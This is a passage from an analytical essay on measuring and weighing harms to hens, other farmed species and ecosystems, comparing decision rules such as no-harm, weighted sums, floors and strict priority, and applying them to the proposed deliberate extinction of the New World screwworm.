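Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* puts the reductions at 63 per cent for disabling pain, 57 per cent for hurtful pain and 70 per cent for annoying pain. Hens endure about three minutes of excruciating pain in every system, mostly from fractures during transport or infections that turn into sepsis. Hens in an aviary spend 1,410 fewer hours in hurtful pain and 4,065 fewer in annoying pain than hens in a furnished cage. The institute is preparing a successor to these 2021 estimates, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, which will extend the analysis from hatchery to slaughter and include the breeding birds and male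 chicks that the earlier comparison left out.

The hours in the cage column add up to about 11,150, but a 60-week laying phase has only 10,080 hours, including nights. The column therefore adds the hours for each cause of pain separately, and it counts an hour twice when a hen has both a broken keel and no room to move. In *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, Schuck-Paim and Alonso argue that intense pain draws attention away from milder pain. If so, a hen spends less time in annoying pain than the table shows.

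Three-quarters of the disabling pain estimated for each caged hen, or 324 hours, depends on the judgement that the frustration of having nowhere to nest is disabling. If a reviewer rated that frustration as hurtful instead, the cage's disabling total would fall to about 108 hours. The aviary, where hens have nests but may break more bones, could then have the higher disabling total. It would still be much better overall under most ways of weighting the intensities of pain. If an hour of disabling pain is as bad as 7 hurtful hours or 100 annoying ones, the cage comes to about 800 disabling-equivalent hours after the change and the aviary to about 425. The cage would be better only if an hour of disabling pain were more than about 50 times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain.

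In Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three outside animal welfare scientists who were new to the method re-estimated four of the institute's figures for farmed chickens, using the same references. For each pair of raters, the study divided the range that their 95 per cent intervals shared by the whole range they covered. The average overlap was mostly below one-half, which suggests that the raters were too sure of their numbers. They agreed more about the severity of sudden harms, such as electrocution and fractures, than about chronic peritonitis (an abdominal infection) or heat stress. Lack of a nest, which the study did not cover, is a long-lasting frustration, so it is probably closer to the harms on which raters disagreed more.

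The institute's estimates were generally lower than the other raters', as one would expect if it errs on the side of caution. Its estimates of heat stress in slower-growing meat chickens were also low, but the institute supports the switch to these breeds, so those estimates could reflect either caution or bias towards the reform. A better test would have independent raters assess the same harm in both the conventional and the reformed system, which this study did not do.

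The comparison may also understate the harm cages do, because most assessments assign a fracture the same severity wherever the animal lives. *The pain echo chamber* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that barren housing makes pain worse and slows healing. In one experiment, hungry chickens with inflamed joints showed no signs of pain while feeding, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids brought the signs back. In another, rodents in enriched housing took less pain relief after surgery than rodents in bare cages. Several of the review's authors work at the Welfare Footprint Institute, so independent confirmation would help, though other researchers ran the experiments.

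An older on-farm study, *Welfare assessment of laying hens in furnished cages and non-cage systems*, had a different result for furnished cages, whose overall welfare scores did not differ significantly from those of non-cage systems. Non-cage hens were more active and less fearful and had stronger bones, while hens in furnished cages had fewer fractures, lower mortality and less dust in the air. The Welfare Footprint method can favour the aviary partly because it measures what hens feel and does not count death as a harm in itself. The higher mortality in non-cage systems may be temporary. A large meta-analysis that Our World in Data cites found higher mortality in the flocks of inexperienced cage-free producers, with the gap closing as they learned.

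Results per hen also leave out the number of hens. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026), in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, warn that restrictions on cages could require larger flocks to meet the same demand for eggs. But based on the figures in the table, the flock would have to grow to about 2.3 times its size before its total hurtful pain matched that of the conventional cages, and it would have to grow even more for disabling and annoying pain to match.

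### Comparing one species with another

The hen calculation compares hens only with other hens, but a developer whose product helps hens and harms shrimp needs to know how much a hen can suffer compared with a shrimp. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives estimates for eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, with the human range set at 1.

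Researchers start by choosing traits that plausibly go with more intense experience, such as anxiety-like behaviour or the ability to weigh one reward against another. They search the literature on each species and estimate how likely it is to have each trait. Several models then turn the traits into a range, and a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with different draws from the uncertain inputs. The result is a distribution for each species. *What is a welfare range?* includes these figures:

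| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's median concerns how intense a chicken's experiences can get, so it is multiplied by the share of the chicken's welfare range that an event takes away. If an injury moves a chicken and a person each down by a tenth of their ranges, the chicken's welfare falls by 0.033 and the person's by 0.1. The median does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, and it does not account for length of life.

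The intervals matter more than the medians. At the median, an injury of that kind to 1,000 chickens counts as much as the same injury to 332 people, but the interval runs from 2 people to 869. The interval for a shrimp runs from no weight at all to more weight than a human being.

The probability that a species is sentient is also uncertain. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives pigs a mean probability of 0.925, chickens 0.876, octopuses 0.783 and bees 0.466. For bees, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.038 and 0.905, a range that covers most possible values. Anyone who uses a welfare range needs to check whether it already includes a discount for the probability of sentience, or they may apply the discount twice.

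Rethink Priorities also makes two contestable assumptions about welfare. The first is hedonism, and an objective-list theorist would object that the estimates therefore leave out friendship and knowledge. The second is valence symmetry, which means that an animal's best pleasures are as good as its worst pains are bad. If the worst pains are in fact much more intense than the best pleasures, and by different amounts in different species, the ranges are wrong.

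The choice of traits also creates a bias, because a low score may partly reflect a lack of research. Biologists have studied pigs far more than shrimp, and they rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. They tend to know least about emotional traits, which are presumably the most relevant.

Heather Browning, a philosopher of animal welfare science, argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023) that the data used to compare animals' welfare fit more than one conclusion. Suppose a frightened pig releases twice as much stress hormone as a frightened sheep. The pig may feel twice as bad, or pigs may release more hormone for the same amount of fear. Measuring the hormone more precisely won't show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the feeling independently. Researchers have to assume that hormone levels relate to fear in a similar way in both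 animals, and this assumption becomes weaker as the animals become less alike.

The problem also arises within a species. The hen calculation assumes that a given fracture hurts a caged hen about as much as a hen in an aviary. This is reasonable for birds of one breed, and far safer than any assumption about how pain in hens compares with pain in shrimp, but the evidence that barren housing amplifies pain counts against it.

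Defenders of interspecies comparison reply that people can't avoid it. A charity that spends its money on pigs instead of shrimp has made a comparison, even if it never wrote down a number. Comparisons between people raise similar doubts, and health economists make them anyway. This is a good reason to make the numbers explicit, but doing so doesn't make them accurate. The estimates are probably most defensible when used to check whether a decision holds across the whole interval. A design that helps a million shrimp and slightly inconveniences one farmer may pass at almost any value above zero. The estimates can't support a decision that depends on whether a chicken's welfare range is 0.3 or 0.4.

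### Ecosystems

The United Nations adopted a standard for measuring ecosystem condition in 2021, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting – Ecosystem Accounting (SEEA EA), which national statistical offices use to keep accounts of ecosystems somewhat as they do of the economy. A condition account starts with variables for an ecosystem's physical, chemical and biological state, such as water level, phosphorus and the number of native plant species. The accountant then sets two reference levels for each variable, one for good condition and one for the worst, and rescales the measurement:

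score = (measured value − worst value) / (good value − worst value)

A marsh with 24 native plant species scores 24/60 = 0.4 if the good value is 60 species and the worst is 0. An accountant can average such scores into an index, but several good scores may hide a very bad one.

The Red List of Ecosystems, from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), assesses how likely an ecosystem type is to collapse. An ecosystem collapses when it loses its defining features and becomes something else, as the Aral Sea did when it largely dried up. Assessors apply five criteria: shrinking area, small remaining area, damage to the physical environment, disruption of biological processes, and the modelled probability of collapse. The overall category is the worst result under any criterion, so a good result on one criterion cannot offset a bad result on another.

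Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal, often expresses damage to ecosystems as a potentially disappeared fraction of species (PDF). An analyst estimates the fraction of species that a land use or pollutant would eliminate locally, then multiplies it by the area affected and the number of years. Suppose a factory yard of 1,000 square metres supports 20 plant species where a woodland would support 50. The fraction is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, and over twenty years the yard causes 0.6 × 1,000 × 20 = 12,000 PDF·m²·years of damage.

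The "potentially disappeared fraction" of species is a model estimate, not a count of missing species. The basic version also treats all species alike, so losing a common weed counts as much as losing an orchid that grows nowhere else. A pesticide that halves every insect population without eliminating any species may score zero.

### The choice of reference state

All of these ecosystem measures compare a place with a reference state, and the choice of reference can change whether a project counts as harmful. Suppose the marsh had 60 native plant species before farmers drained part of it in 1800, 20 in 1990 after a century of pollution, and 24 today. A developer wants to install pumps that would reduce the number to 21. If the reference is the marsh before it was drained, its score would fall from 0.40 (24/60) to 0.35 (21/60), and the pumps would count as harmful. If the reference is 1990,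 the marsh would be above its reference level both before and after the pumps were installed, so an accountant who caps scores at 1 would record no change.

The factory yard has the same problem. If the analyst compares it with the surrounding farmland, which has 25 species, instead of the woodland, the fraction drops to 1 − 20/25 = 0.2 and the damage to 4,000. The yard would then be a better choice than a rival site whose score stayed at 8,000, although the rival would be better if woodland were the reference.

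The IUCN limits assessors' freedom to choose a baseline by fixing the dates in advance. Under its criterion for shrinking area, an ecosystem type is endangered if it has lost at least half its area over 50 years or at least 70 per cent since about 1750. A swamp forest that has lost 75 per cent of its area since 1750, but only 10 per cent in the past 50 years, is endangered over the longer period but not threatened over the shorter one. Assessors use the worse result, so nobody can improve the forest's status by choosing a recent baseline.

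A late reference state makes it easier for a product to pass if the ecosystem was already damaged, as the marsh was by pollution before 1990. But an old reference state can set a standard that is impossible to meet. On McShane's plains, a score based on the old shortgrass prairie could penalise a mix of species better suited to a warmer climate. A regulator judging a product could fix an early reference state, leave the scores uncapped and look mainly at the change that the product causes. This would count the damage done by the pumps without blaming their developer for what happened in 1800, but it would not settle what to plant on the plains.

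### Adding animals to life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment has a social branch, which examines how a product affects workers, consumers and local communities. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2009 guidelines described human wellbeing as the ultimate goal of sustainable development. But a review of 1,460 life-cycle studies found only 24 that included animal welfare at all, and many of those did so marginally.

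Mann, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a non-speciesist social life cycle assessment*, call this speciesism, which means treating animals differently from people without an ethical justification. They argue that an assessment would still be speciesist if it added a few minimum standards for animals, just as it would still be racist if it added only a few minimum standards for one human ethnic group. They want analysts to take the wellbeing of all sentient beings as seriously as that of people, and use farm animals as the test case.

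The proposal distinguishes how an animal fares while alive, from breeding to slaughter, from how long it lives and whether somebody kills it. Animal scientists often conflate these or leave them out. Many utilitarians care mainly about suffering, while defenders of animal rights object even to painless killing, so an assessment that reports both dimensions is useful to both groups. Mann and colleagues suggest the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a promising way to combine them, since it multiplies quality of life by time. They also suggest a malus, a fixed penalty for animal products compared with plant products, and leave its size to further research.

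Extending the QALY to animals needs weights between species, so it has all the difficulties of the welfare ranges. Animals that exist only because of the product pose another problem. A dairy that keeps 100 contented cows for six years each, at a quality of 0.7, produces 420 cow QALYs, and closing it produces none, so by this count dairy farming benefits cows. Mann and colleagues cite the philosopher Tatjana Višak's reply that utilitarians should consider only lives that are actually lived, and real cows would probably benefit if nobody killed them. An analyst who accepts the reply counts the years lost to slaughter as a harm, while one who rejects it may count the years of life the dairy creates as a benefit. Mann and colleagues expect animal-based foods to have the larger social footprint in most cases, but that depends heavily on which method the analyst uses.

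The proposal is also difficult to put into practice, because developers of social life-cycle assessment choose indicators by consulting the people affected, and animals can't take part. Veterinarians have been proposed as their representatives, but a Swiss survey on the killing of animals suggested that vets might be more speciesist than the public. Where farm data are missing, Mann and colleagues would let an analyst use figures for a typical system, such as a standard organic dairy in Denmark. This makes the assessment affordable, but it can't distinguish a good Danish organic dairy from a bad one.

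### Before and after release

The more of the calculation that can come from earlier studies, the more these measures help a designer who does not yet have a product to test.

| Measure | What a designer can estimate before release | What needs monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| QALY | Health gains in clinical trials | Rare side effects and long-term survival |
| WELLBY | A forecast from similar products | Satisfaction once the novelty has worn off |
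| Five Domains | A list of likely harms | Harms that nobody listed |
| Hours of pain | Duration and intensity of known harms | How many animals each harm affects |
| SEEA EA condition account | The starting score of a site | The actual change in that score |
| Red List of Ecosystems | Whether the site belongs to a threatened type | Decline over decades, usually from many causes |
| PDF | Modelled losses from land use and emissions | Whether the species really disappear |

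Measuring hours of pain is particularly useful for comparing designs. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* applies the Welfare Footprint method to the choice of whether to give cattle shade. The analysis divides each hot day into segments by how the heat is likely to feel, and counts only the discomfort of being too hot, not any resulting disease. A rancher can use such an estimate before buying shade cloth. The estimate would be wrong if the cattle avoided the shade or if a few dominant animals kept the others out.

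Monitoring of a new technology has to continue until its users are typical and have had time to learn. Mortality in the first aviary flocks, for example, reflected the farmers' inexperience as well as the effects of the building. Trials run by experts can overstate the welfare that a system will provide in normal use, because ordinary farmers may never manage a shed as well.

*Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals* found that inspectors of laying hens could check three indicators (plumage damage, injurious pecking and records of deaths from pecking wounds) and cover the same welfare consequences as with six. But an inspector who looks only for pecking damage will miss other harms that a new technology introduces. New products probably need a wider set of indicators at first, and regulators can drop some later.

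Monitoring a product does almost nothing to improve estimates of animals' welfare ranges. Ten years of records from a shrimp farm may show how many shrimp died and how they behaved, but they would not solve Browning's problem, and only better research on sentience could narrow the estimates.

For the other measures, monitoring works only if someone has recorded conditions beforehand. If the marsh has 21 plant species five years after the pumps arrive, the regulator needs the earlier count of 24 to know that the number has fallen. The regulator also needs data from a similar marsh without pumps to distinguish the pumps' effect from that of a dry decade. The developer has to arrange both before release, when the product's harms are still hypothetical and it has little commercial reason to pay for the survey.

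## Choosing a rule for conflicts between people, animals and ecosystems

A developer who measures a product's effects will often find that it helps one group and harms another. One Health, an approach to health policy that considers people, animals and the environment together, is an obvious place to look for a rule about such conflicts. In May 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) set up an expert panel on One Health. Later that year the panel defined it as an approach that "aims to sustainably balance and optimize the health of people, animals, and ecosystems".

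The panel reviewed existing definitions before writing its own, which the four organisations endorsed, according to *The One Health High-Level Expert Panel (OHHLEP)*. Adisasmito, Almuhairi and colleagues (2022), in *One Health*, list the principles behind the definition, none of which ranks people, animals or ecosystems above the others. "Equity" applies to sectors and disciplines, such as medicine and veterinary science, and "parity" means equality among people. The principle closest to a rule for conflicts is "equilibrium", a harmonious balance between people, animals and the environment, but the panel does not explain how to recognise that balance.

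### Why nobody can maximise all three

Someone can maximise the welfare of people, animals and ecosystems at once only if a single option is best for all three. Sometimes their interests align, as when vaccinating dogs against rabies protects dogs, their owners and wild carnivores. But a village that drains its floodplain to grow food takes habitat from water birds, and no way of dividing the land maximises both food and habitat.

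Suppose a regulator can approve only one of three projects. Project A is a crowded fish farm that lets a wild river recover, B is a cattle vaccine, and C is a drainage scheme that protects a town and its livestock from floods but dries out a marsh. The table shows each project's hypothetical effects compared with doing nothing, in points on a common scale.

| Project | People | Animals | Ecosystems | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 1, 1, 3 |
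|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −4 | +1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | +3 | +3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | +12 | +2 | −3 | 11 | 5 |

Project C is best for people, B for animals and A for ecosystems, so an instruction to optimise all three neither selects a project nor rules one out. The regulator has to decide what "balance" means, because the definition leaves that open.

### How One Health handles conflicts

When a policy has no rule for these conflicts, the people who carry it out have to choose, and critics of One Health think they usually favour humans. Norwegian authorities cull every pig on a farm where they find livestock-associated MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. It can be dangerous to hospital patients but seldom makes pigs ill, and researchers found that farm workers had carried it onto the Norwegian farms. The Netherlands does not cull for it because more than 70 per cent of Dutch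 pig herds have it. In *One Health as a moral dilemma* (2018), van Herten, Bovenkerk and Verweij struggle to see how culling benefits Norwegian pigs. They argue that if animal health deserves protection only when it contributes to human health, One Health is just another label for public health.

The same article also shows why officials might prefer a vague concept. Doctors, vets and ministries can cooperate under the name One Health without agreeing on what they ultimately want. Under a One Health policy, Dutch farms cut their use of antibiotics by 64 per cent between 2009 and 2016. But the vagueness did not help when interests clashed. Q fever, a disease that goats pass to people, killed 74 people in a Dutch outbreak. The food industry delayed an effective response, and the government eventually culled 50,000 pregnant goats.

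In *One health's "Jurassic Park moment"*, Beever and Morar (2025) agree that One Health still puts human health first, though they see signs of a shift. *Who is the biological patient?* is more favourable to the panel's definition, describing it as more comprehensive than earlier ones and more attentive to non-human health.

In *A bolder One Health*, Coghlan, Coghlan and colleagues (2021) argue that the One Health movement should give up the assumption that only humans matter much for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped start the modern animal movement, is a co-author. The paper proposes that One Health oppose most intensive animal farming instead of monitoring the pathogens it produces, promote plant-based diets, and return large areas of farmland to native vegetation. Coghlan and colleagues expect these changes to improve human, animal and environmental health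 at the same time.

Where they are right, there is no conflict to settle. But they acknowledge that difficult trade-offs would remain, such as when action on climate change or farming hurts poor people. They also leave open whether an animal's interests count equally with comparable human interests or somewhat less. Their proposal makes sure that effects on animals and ecosystems are recorded honestly, but a regulator would still need to know how to combine them.

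*Defining One Health* proposes rewording the definition to aim only at healthy ecosystems and to count people and animals as parts of them. This leaves one quantity to optimise instead of three. The conflict remains when that quantity is measured, because somebody has to decide how much a sick child or a dry marsh lowers the health of the whole.

### Four rules

The no-harm rule admits a project only if it makes none of the three groups worse off. In the table it admits only B, which neither set of weights ranks first. A regulator can apply this rule without comparing a person's gain with a marsh's loss, which makes it comparatively easy to enforce. But a tiny loss to one group blocks any gain to the others, however large. A developer can sometimes get round this by adding a remedy. If the drainage company also restores another marsh worth 3 points, the combined project scores (+12, +2, 0)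 and passes, provided the second marsh really replaces the first.

The rule also depends on what counts as a group. C raises the animal total by 2, but it might help many cattle while drowning a few hares. A rule against harming any individual animal would reject almost everything, including most ploughing.

A weighted sum multiplies each group's change by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, C comes first with 11 points. If ecosystem points count three times, A comes first with 9 and C comes last. If animal and ecosystem points both count three times, B comes first with 12, against 9 for C and 1 for A. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the results could justify any of the three projects, so a regulator would have to fix the weights beforehand.

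The result of equal weighting depends on the units, so it isn't neutral. If an accountant scores ecosystems from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the ecosystem column becomes +10, 0 and −30. Equal weights then favour A, which scores 16 against 6 for B and −16 for C, although the projects haven't changed. Welfare ranges offer some basis for weighting people against other species, with very wide margins of error. No similar basis exists for weighing a hen's hours of pain against a marsh's lost orchids.

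A floor is a level below which no group may fall, whatever the others gain. To apply one, the regulator needs to know each group's starting level. Suppose animals start at 23 points with a floor of 20, ecosystems start at 45 with a floor of 40, and people are well above their floor. A would lower animals to 19, so it fails. B and C pass, and the regulator needs a second rule to choose between them. An equal-weight sum would pick C. But if earlier projects had lowered ecosystems to 42, C would lower them to 39, and only B would pass.

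Floors are attractive because they allow small losses in exchange for large gains while preventing disasters. But they also let developers reduce welfare all the way to the floor, and the first developer to apply can use up the whole allowance. If a group is already below its floor, as many farmed animals arguably are, the rule needs a clause specifying whether a project must lift the group above it or only avoid making things worse.

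Strict priority ranks the groups and considers a lower group only when options are equally good for every group above it. C wins if people come first, B if animals do, and A if ecosystems do. The rule is simple, and an inspector could apply it with a single column of the table. But if people come first, a project that gives them 1 point ranks above doing nothing even if animals and ecosystems lose 1,000 points each, which few people would accept.

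The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer's "two factor egalitarianism", which van Herten and colleagues recommend for disease control, avoids this by ranking interests as well as groups. A basic human interest, such as staying alive, takes priority over an animal's basic interest, but an animal's basic interest outweighs a peripheral human one. Culling would then be acceptable to protect people from death or severe suffering when no reasonable alternative, such as vaccination, exists, but never for economic reasons alone.

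Much then depends on which interests are basic, and it is debatable whether eating meat is a peripheral interest in a rich country. Van Herten and colleagues also concede that the principle leaves unclear how to weigh environmental interests. In a Dutch survey they cite, 39 per cent of people who gave human and animal interests equal consideration rejected culling healthy animals even to protect human life, as did 19 per cent of those who considered humans superior. A regulator therefore can't expect everyone to accept VanDeVeer's ranking, even in the cases where it seems clearest.

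### What the impossibility theorems show

A regulator who distrusts the points could ignore their size and only rank the projects by each group's interests. People would rank them C, A, B. Someone voting on behalf of the animals would rank them B, C, A, and someone voting for the ecosystems A, B, C. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so whichever project the regulator approves, a majority prefers another.

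The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent overall ranking while also meeting three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place it higher. Second, the order of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. Third, no single voter may always get their way.

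Each of the rules above avoids the contradiction by dropping one of Arrow's assumptions. Strict priority makes one group a dictator in Arrow's sense, since that group's preference always decides. The no-harm rule does not produce a complete ranking, because it can reject both A and C without establishing which is worse. Weighted sums and floors depend on how much each group gains or how well off it is, which is information Arrow excluded.

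The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each voter's gains more finely does not avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem unless the gains can also be compared between voters. Better animal studies and ecosystem accounts will therefore not settle a regulator's conflicts by themselves. Somebody also has to set a common threshold or an exchange rate between the welfare of people, animals and ecosystems, and defend it as a moral judgement. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every such judgement is arbitrary.

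A different group of theorems concerns projects that change how many beings exist. Suppose 1,000 hens each have a life worth 10 points, for a total of 10,000. A million hens with lives barely worth living, at 0.02 points each, total 20,000. Maximising the total therefore means choosing the million hens, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids this but can favour creating miserable animals. If 100 animals live in torment at −10 each, adding 100 more at −5 raises the average to −7.5.

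From 2000 onwards the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published theorems showing that this difficulty is general. Roughly, his conditions require a theory to avoid conclusions like Parfit's, to avoid preferring adding bad lives to adding good ones, and to give reasonable priority to those who are worse off. Each condition seems hard to deny, but no complete ranking of populations satisfies all of them. Every complete theory therefore has at least one consequence that seems clearly wrong to most people. This does not prove that every theory is wrong, and some philosophers respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

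These theorems affect the choice of whether to farm animals, as in the earlier puzzle about whether closing a dairy deprives cows of good years, but not the choice between two sheds for the same flock. They apply only to beings with welfare, so they have no direct bearing on how to compare a marsh with a person.

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied impossibility theorems to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He argued that an AI system making high-stakes decisions should not maximise a single fixed objective, because any such objective would sometimes violate a strong moral intuition. The designer should instead build in uncertainty, either by leaving some outcomes unranked or by spreading probability over several rankings. This is sensible advice for a machine that can refer hard cases to a person. It helps a regulator less, because the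 regulator has to decide those cases, and leaving two options unranked usually means that the existing situation continues.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems support "human and ecological flourishing", and that users and communities decide which goals a system pursues. This protects people from having someone else's idea of a good life imposed on them. However, all the users are human, so people would choose the rule for conflicts between their own flourishing and that of ecosystems.

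### Animal ethics against environmental ethics

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can consistently give both animals and ecosystems a column, as the table has done so far. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended Aldo Leopold's land ethic. On his reading, an individual animal's worth depends on its contribution to the living community. Killing deer that are stripping a hillside can therefore be a duty, even though only the deer can suffer. Callicott also thought that farm animals could not be liberated, because they were products of human breeding and had no natural behaviour to return to.

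Mark Sagoff reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce* (1984). Most wild animals die young, from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Sagoff argued that if people ought to prevent animal suffering wherever they can, they ought to protect wild animals from these harms, and might have to turn wilderness into something like a well-run farm. Environmentalists want wilderness left wild, so he concluded that an environmentalist could not be an animal liberationist.

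Dale Jamieson replied in *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic* (1998) that only sentient beings have value in the primary sense, because things can go well or badly from their point of view. In his account, sentient beings can still value a forest for its own sake, as a person might value a painting without wanting to use it. The forest's value is derivative because it depends on someone who values it, but it need not be weak or merely instrumental. Jamieson also pointed out that animal advocates and environmentalists share many opponents, including intensive farming.

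Each position implies a different way of filling in the table. Callicott's essay largely removes the animal column and counts animals as parts of the ecosystem, though he later softened his view and looked for a theory that could include duties to animals as well as to the land. Sagoff's argument implies that if wild animals get full weight in the animal column, their suffering will outweigh nearly everything else. Jamieson would keep the ecosystem column but base its numbers on what sentient beings need and care about.

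Jamieson's reply refutes the claim that the two movements are incompatible in principle, but hard cases remain. Animal ethicists disagree about culling, for example. Singer would accept killing some healthy animals if it prevented a disease from harming many more, while Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, would not sacrifice any of them for the good of the whole. Sagoff's argument was also mostly hypothetical in 1984 because nobody had a precise way to remove a cause of suffering from the wild, but gene technology could soon provide one.

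### The New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, including people. The female lays eggs in a wound or a body opening such as the nose, and the larvae burrow inwards as they feed. The wound grows and often becomes infected, and an untreated animal can die. Reports of human cases suggest this death is slow and painful.

People fight the fly mainly with the sterile insect technique. A factory breeds huge numbers of screwworms and sterilises them with radiation, and aircraft then release them. A wild female that mates with a sterile male has no viable offspring, so the population shrinks. The United States eliminated the fly this way in 1966, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*. But the fly returned, and the country recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's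 *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The United States and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and kept it out by releasing sterile flies in Panama.

That barrier failed in 2023. By 20 January 2026 the outbreak in Central America and Mexico had reached more than 148,000 animals and 1,190 people, seven of whom had died (North Dakota Department of Health and Human Services, *New World Screwworm*). By early June there were about 185,000 animal cases and more than 2,100 human cases (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *New World Screwworm*, 2026). The animal count has since passed 209,400 (CDC, *New World Screwworm Outbreak*). Mexico alone had recorded 806 human cases and nine deaths by 23 October (Por Esto, *Yucatán suma tres casos humanos de miasis y alcanza 57 acumulados*, 2026). About 61 per cent of Mexico's confirmed patients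 were over 60 (Excélsior, *Aumentan a 780 los casos de gusano barrenador en humanos*).

The screwworm fly reached Texas in June 2026. By 29 November the United States had confirmed 191 infested animals, 104 of them in November (KEDT, *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge*, 2026). The CDC reports no human infestations acquired in the country. Cold weather may slow the spread, since two or three days in the 40s Fahrenheit would kill many of the flies. But Florida and California have ideal climates for them, and an Arizona official expects a population explosion if they arrive there this winter (KJZZ, *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role*, 2026). Davies reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. A larger factory, able to produce 300 million flies a week,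 should open in Texas in April.

All these counts probably miss many animals. Almost nobody inspects wild deer, and only two of the American cases involved wildlife, both elk. Por Esto also reports a warning from Mexico's animal health agency that ranchers in Campeche are hiding cases because they fear quarantine.

### The proposal to make it extinct

Better technology could remove the screwworm fly everywhere. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues discuss whether anyone should use such technology. The group, which met at a workshop in 2024, includes philosophers, ecologists and social scientists. They describe screwworm as a leading candidate for full extinction, meaning that no flies would survive outside special holding facilities.

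Researchers have already made a fly strain whose females die as larvae unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. If a factory leaves out the antibiotic when it rears flies for release, only males survive. This is cheaper, and males can be sterilised with less radiation than females, so they stay fitter and mate more often. They also have no sterile females to distract them from wild ones. A factory could instead release these males without sterilising them, so that they pass on the female-killing gene for a few generations. A gene drive, which makes nearly all offspring inherit a chosen gene, could spread it through the population for many generations, but this would need more research.

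The main argument for extinction is that it would reduce suffering, with food security and human health as further benefits. Kaebnick and colleagues add that people arguably have a greater responsibility for animals in their care than for wild ones. They also think the recent resurgence suggests that only complete eradication may be permanent.

One argument against eradicating the fly is that it may do something useful, such as limiting deer numbers or feeding predators. Its ecological role is not well studied, though some research suggests that it is not vital, and its long absence from North and Central America had no known substantial effect on the environment. That absence is a useful natural experiment, but it proves little if nobody looked carefully for effects. South America, where the fly still lives across most of the continent, could also respond differently to losing it.

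The screwworm may also have value for its own sake. Hardly anyone admires screwworms, so every species would need to have this value simply by being a species, and philosophers dispute whether such value exists. Most of the group found the case for the screwworm's extinction compelling, but they hold that deliberate extinction could be acceptable only extremely rarely. Members of the group add in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* that economic interest alone would not justify it.

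### Applying the rules to the screwworm

The realistic alternative to extinction is to clear the fly from North and Central America again and hold it at Panama. The table compares both options with only treating infested animals. The numbers are invented, but their signs follow the evidence above. The −2 stands for the permanent loss of a species and any ecological effects in South America.

| Option | People | Animals | Ecosystems |
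|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the barrier | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| Extinction | +4 | +9 | −2 |

The no-harm rule allows the barrier and forbids extinction, but that result depends entirely on the −2. A regulator who values a species only for what it does, and who accepts that this one does little, would write 0 and allow both. A stricter regulator might measure ecosystem condition by counting native species. Losing the fly would then count as harm to the Texas ecosystem, so the no-harm rule would have forbidden the campaign that succeeded in 1966.

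With equal weights, extinction wins by 11 points to 9. It stays ahead as long as an ecosystem point counts for less than twice as much as the others, and at exactly twice the two options tie at 9. If the barrier keeps failing, its benefits shrink and the case for extinction becomes stronger. But the FAO attributes the outbreak partly to increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance. Governments could address all three without causing an extinction, so the failure in 2023 is weaker evidence for extinction than Kaebnick and colleagues suggest.

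Whether a floor counts for or against the proposal depends on what the floor protects. A floor that forbids driving any species to extinction would rule out the proposal. A floor under animal welfare could require people to prevent animals from being eaten alive wherever they can. The barrier fails that test because it leaves the animals of South America unprotected. The two floors conflict, though perhaps less than it seems, because keeping a breeding colony in a secure building would preserve the species in a limited sense and allow people to reverse the decision.

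A strict priority rule that puts people first favours extinction, and would do so even if the only human benefit were slightly cheaper beef. The Hastings Center's remark about economic interest shows that the group does not hold this view. Putting ecosystems first favours the barrier. VanDeVeer's principle probably favours extinction, since a calf has a basic interest in not being eaten alive and a more complex mind than a fly. However, the principle does not clearly account for the value of a species.

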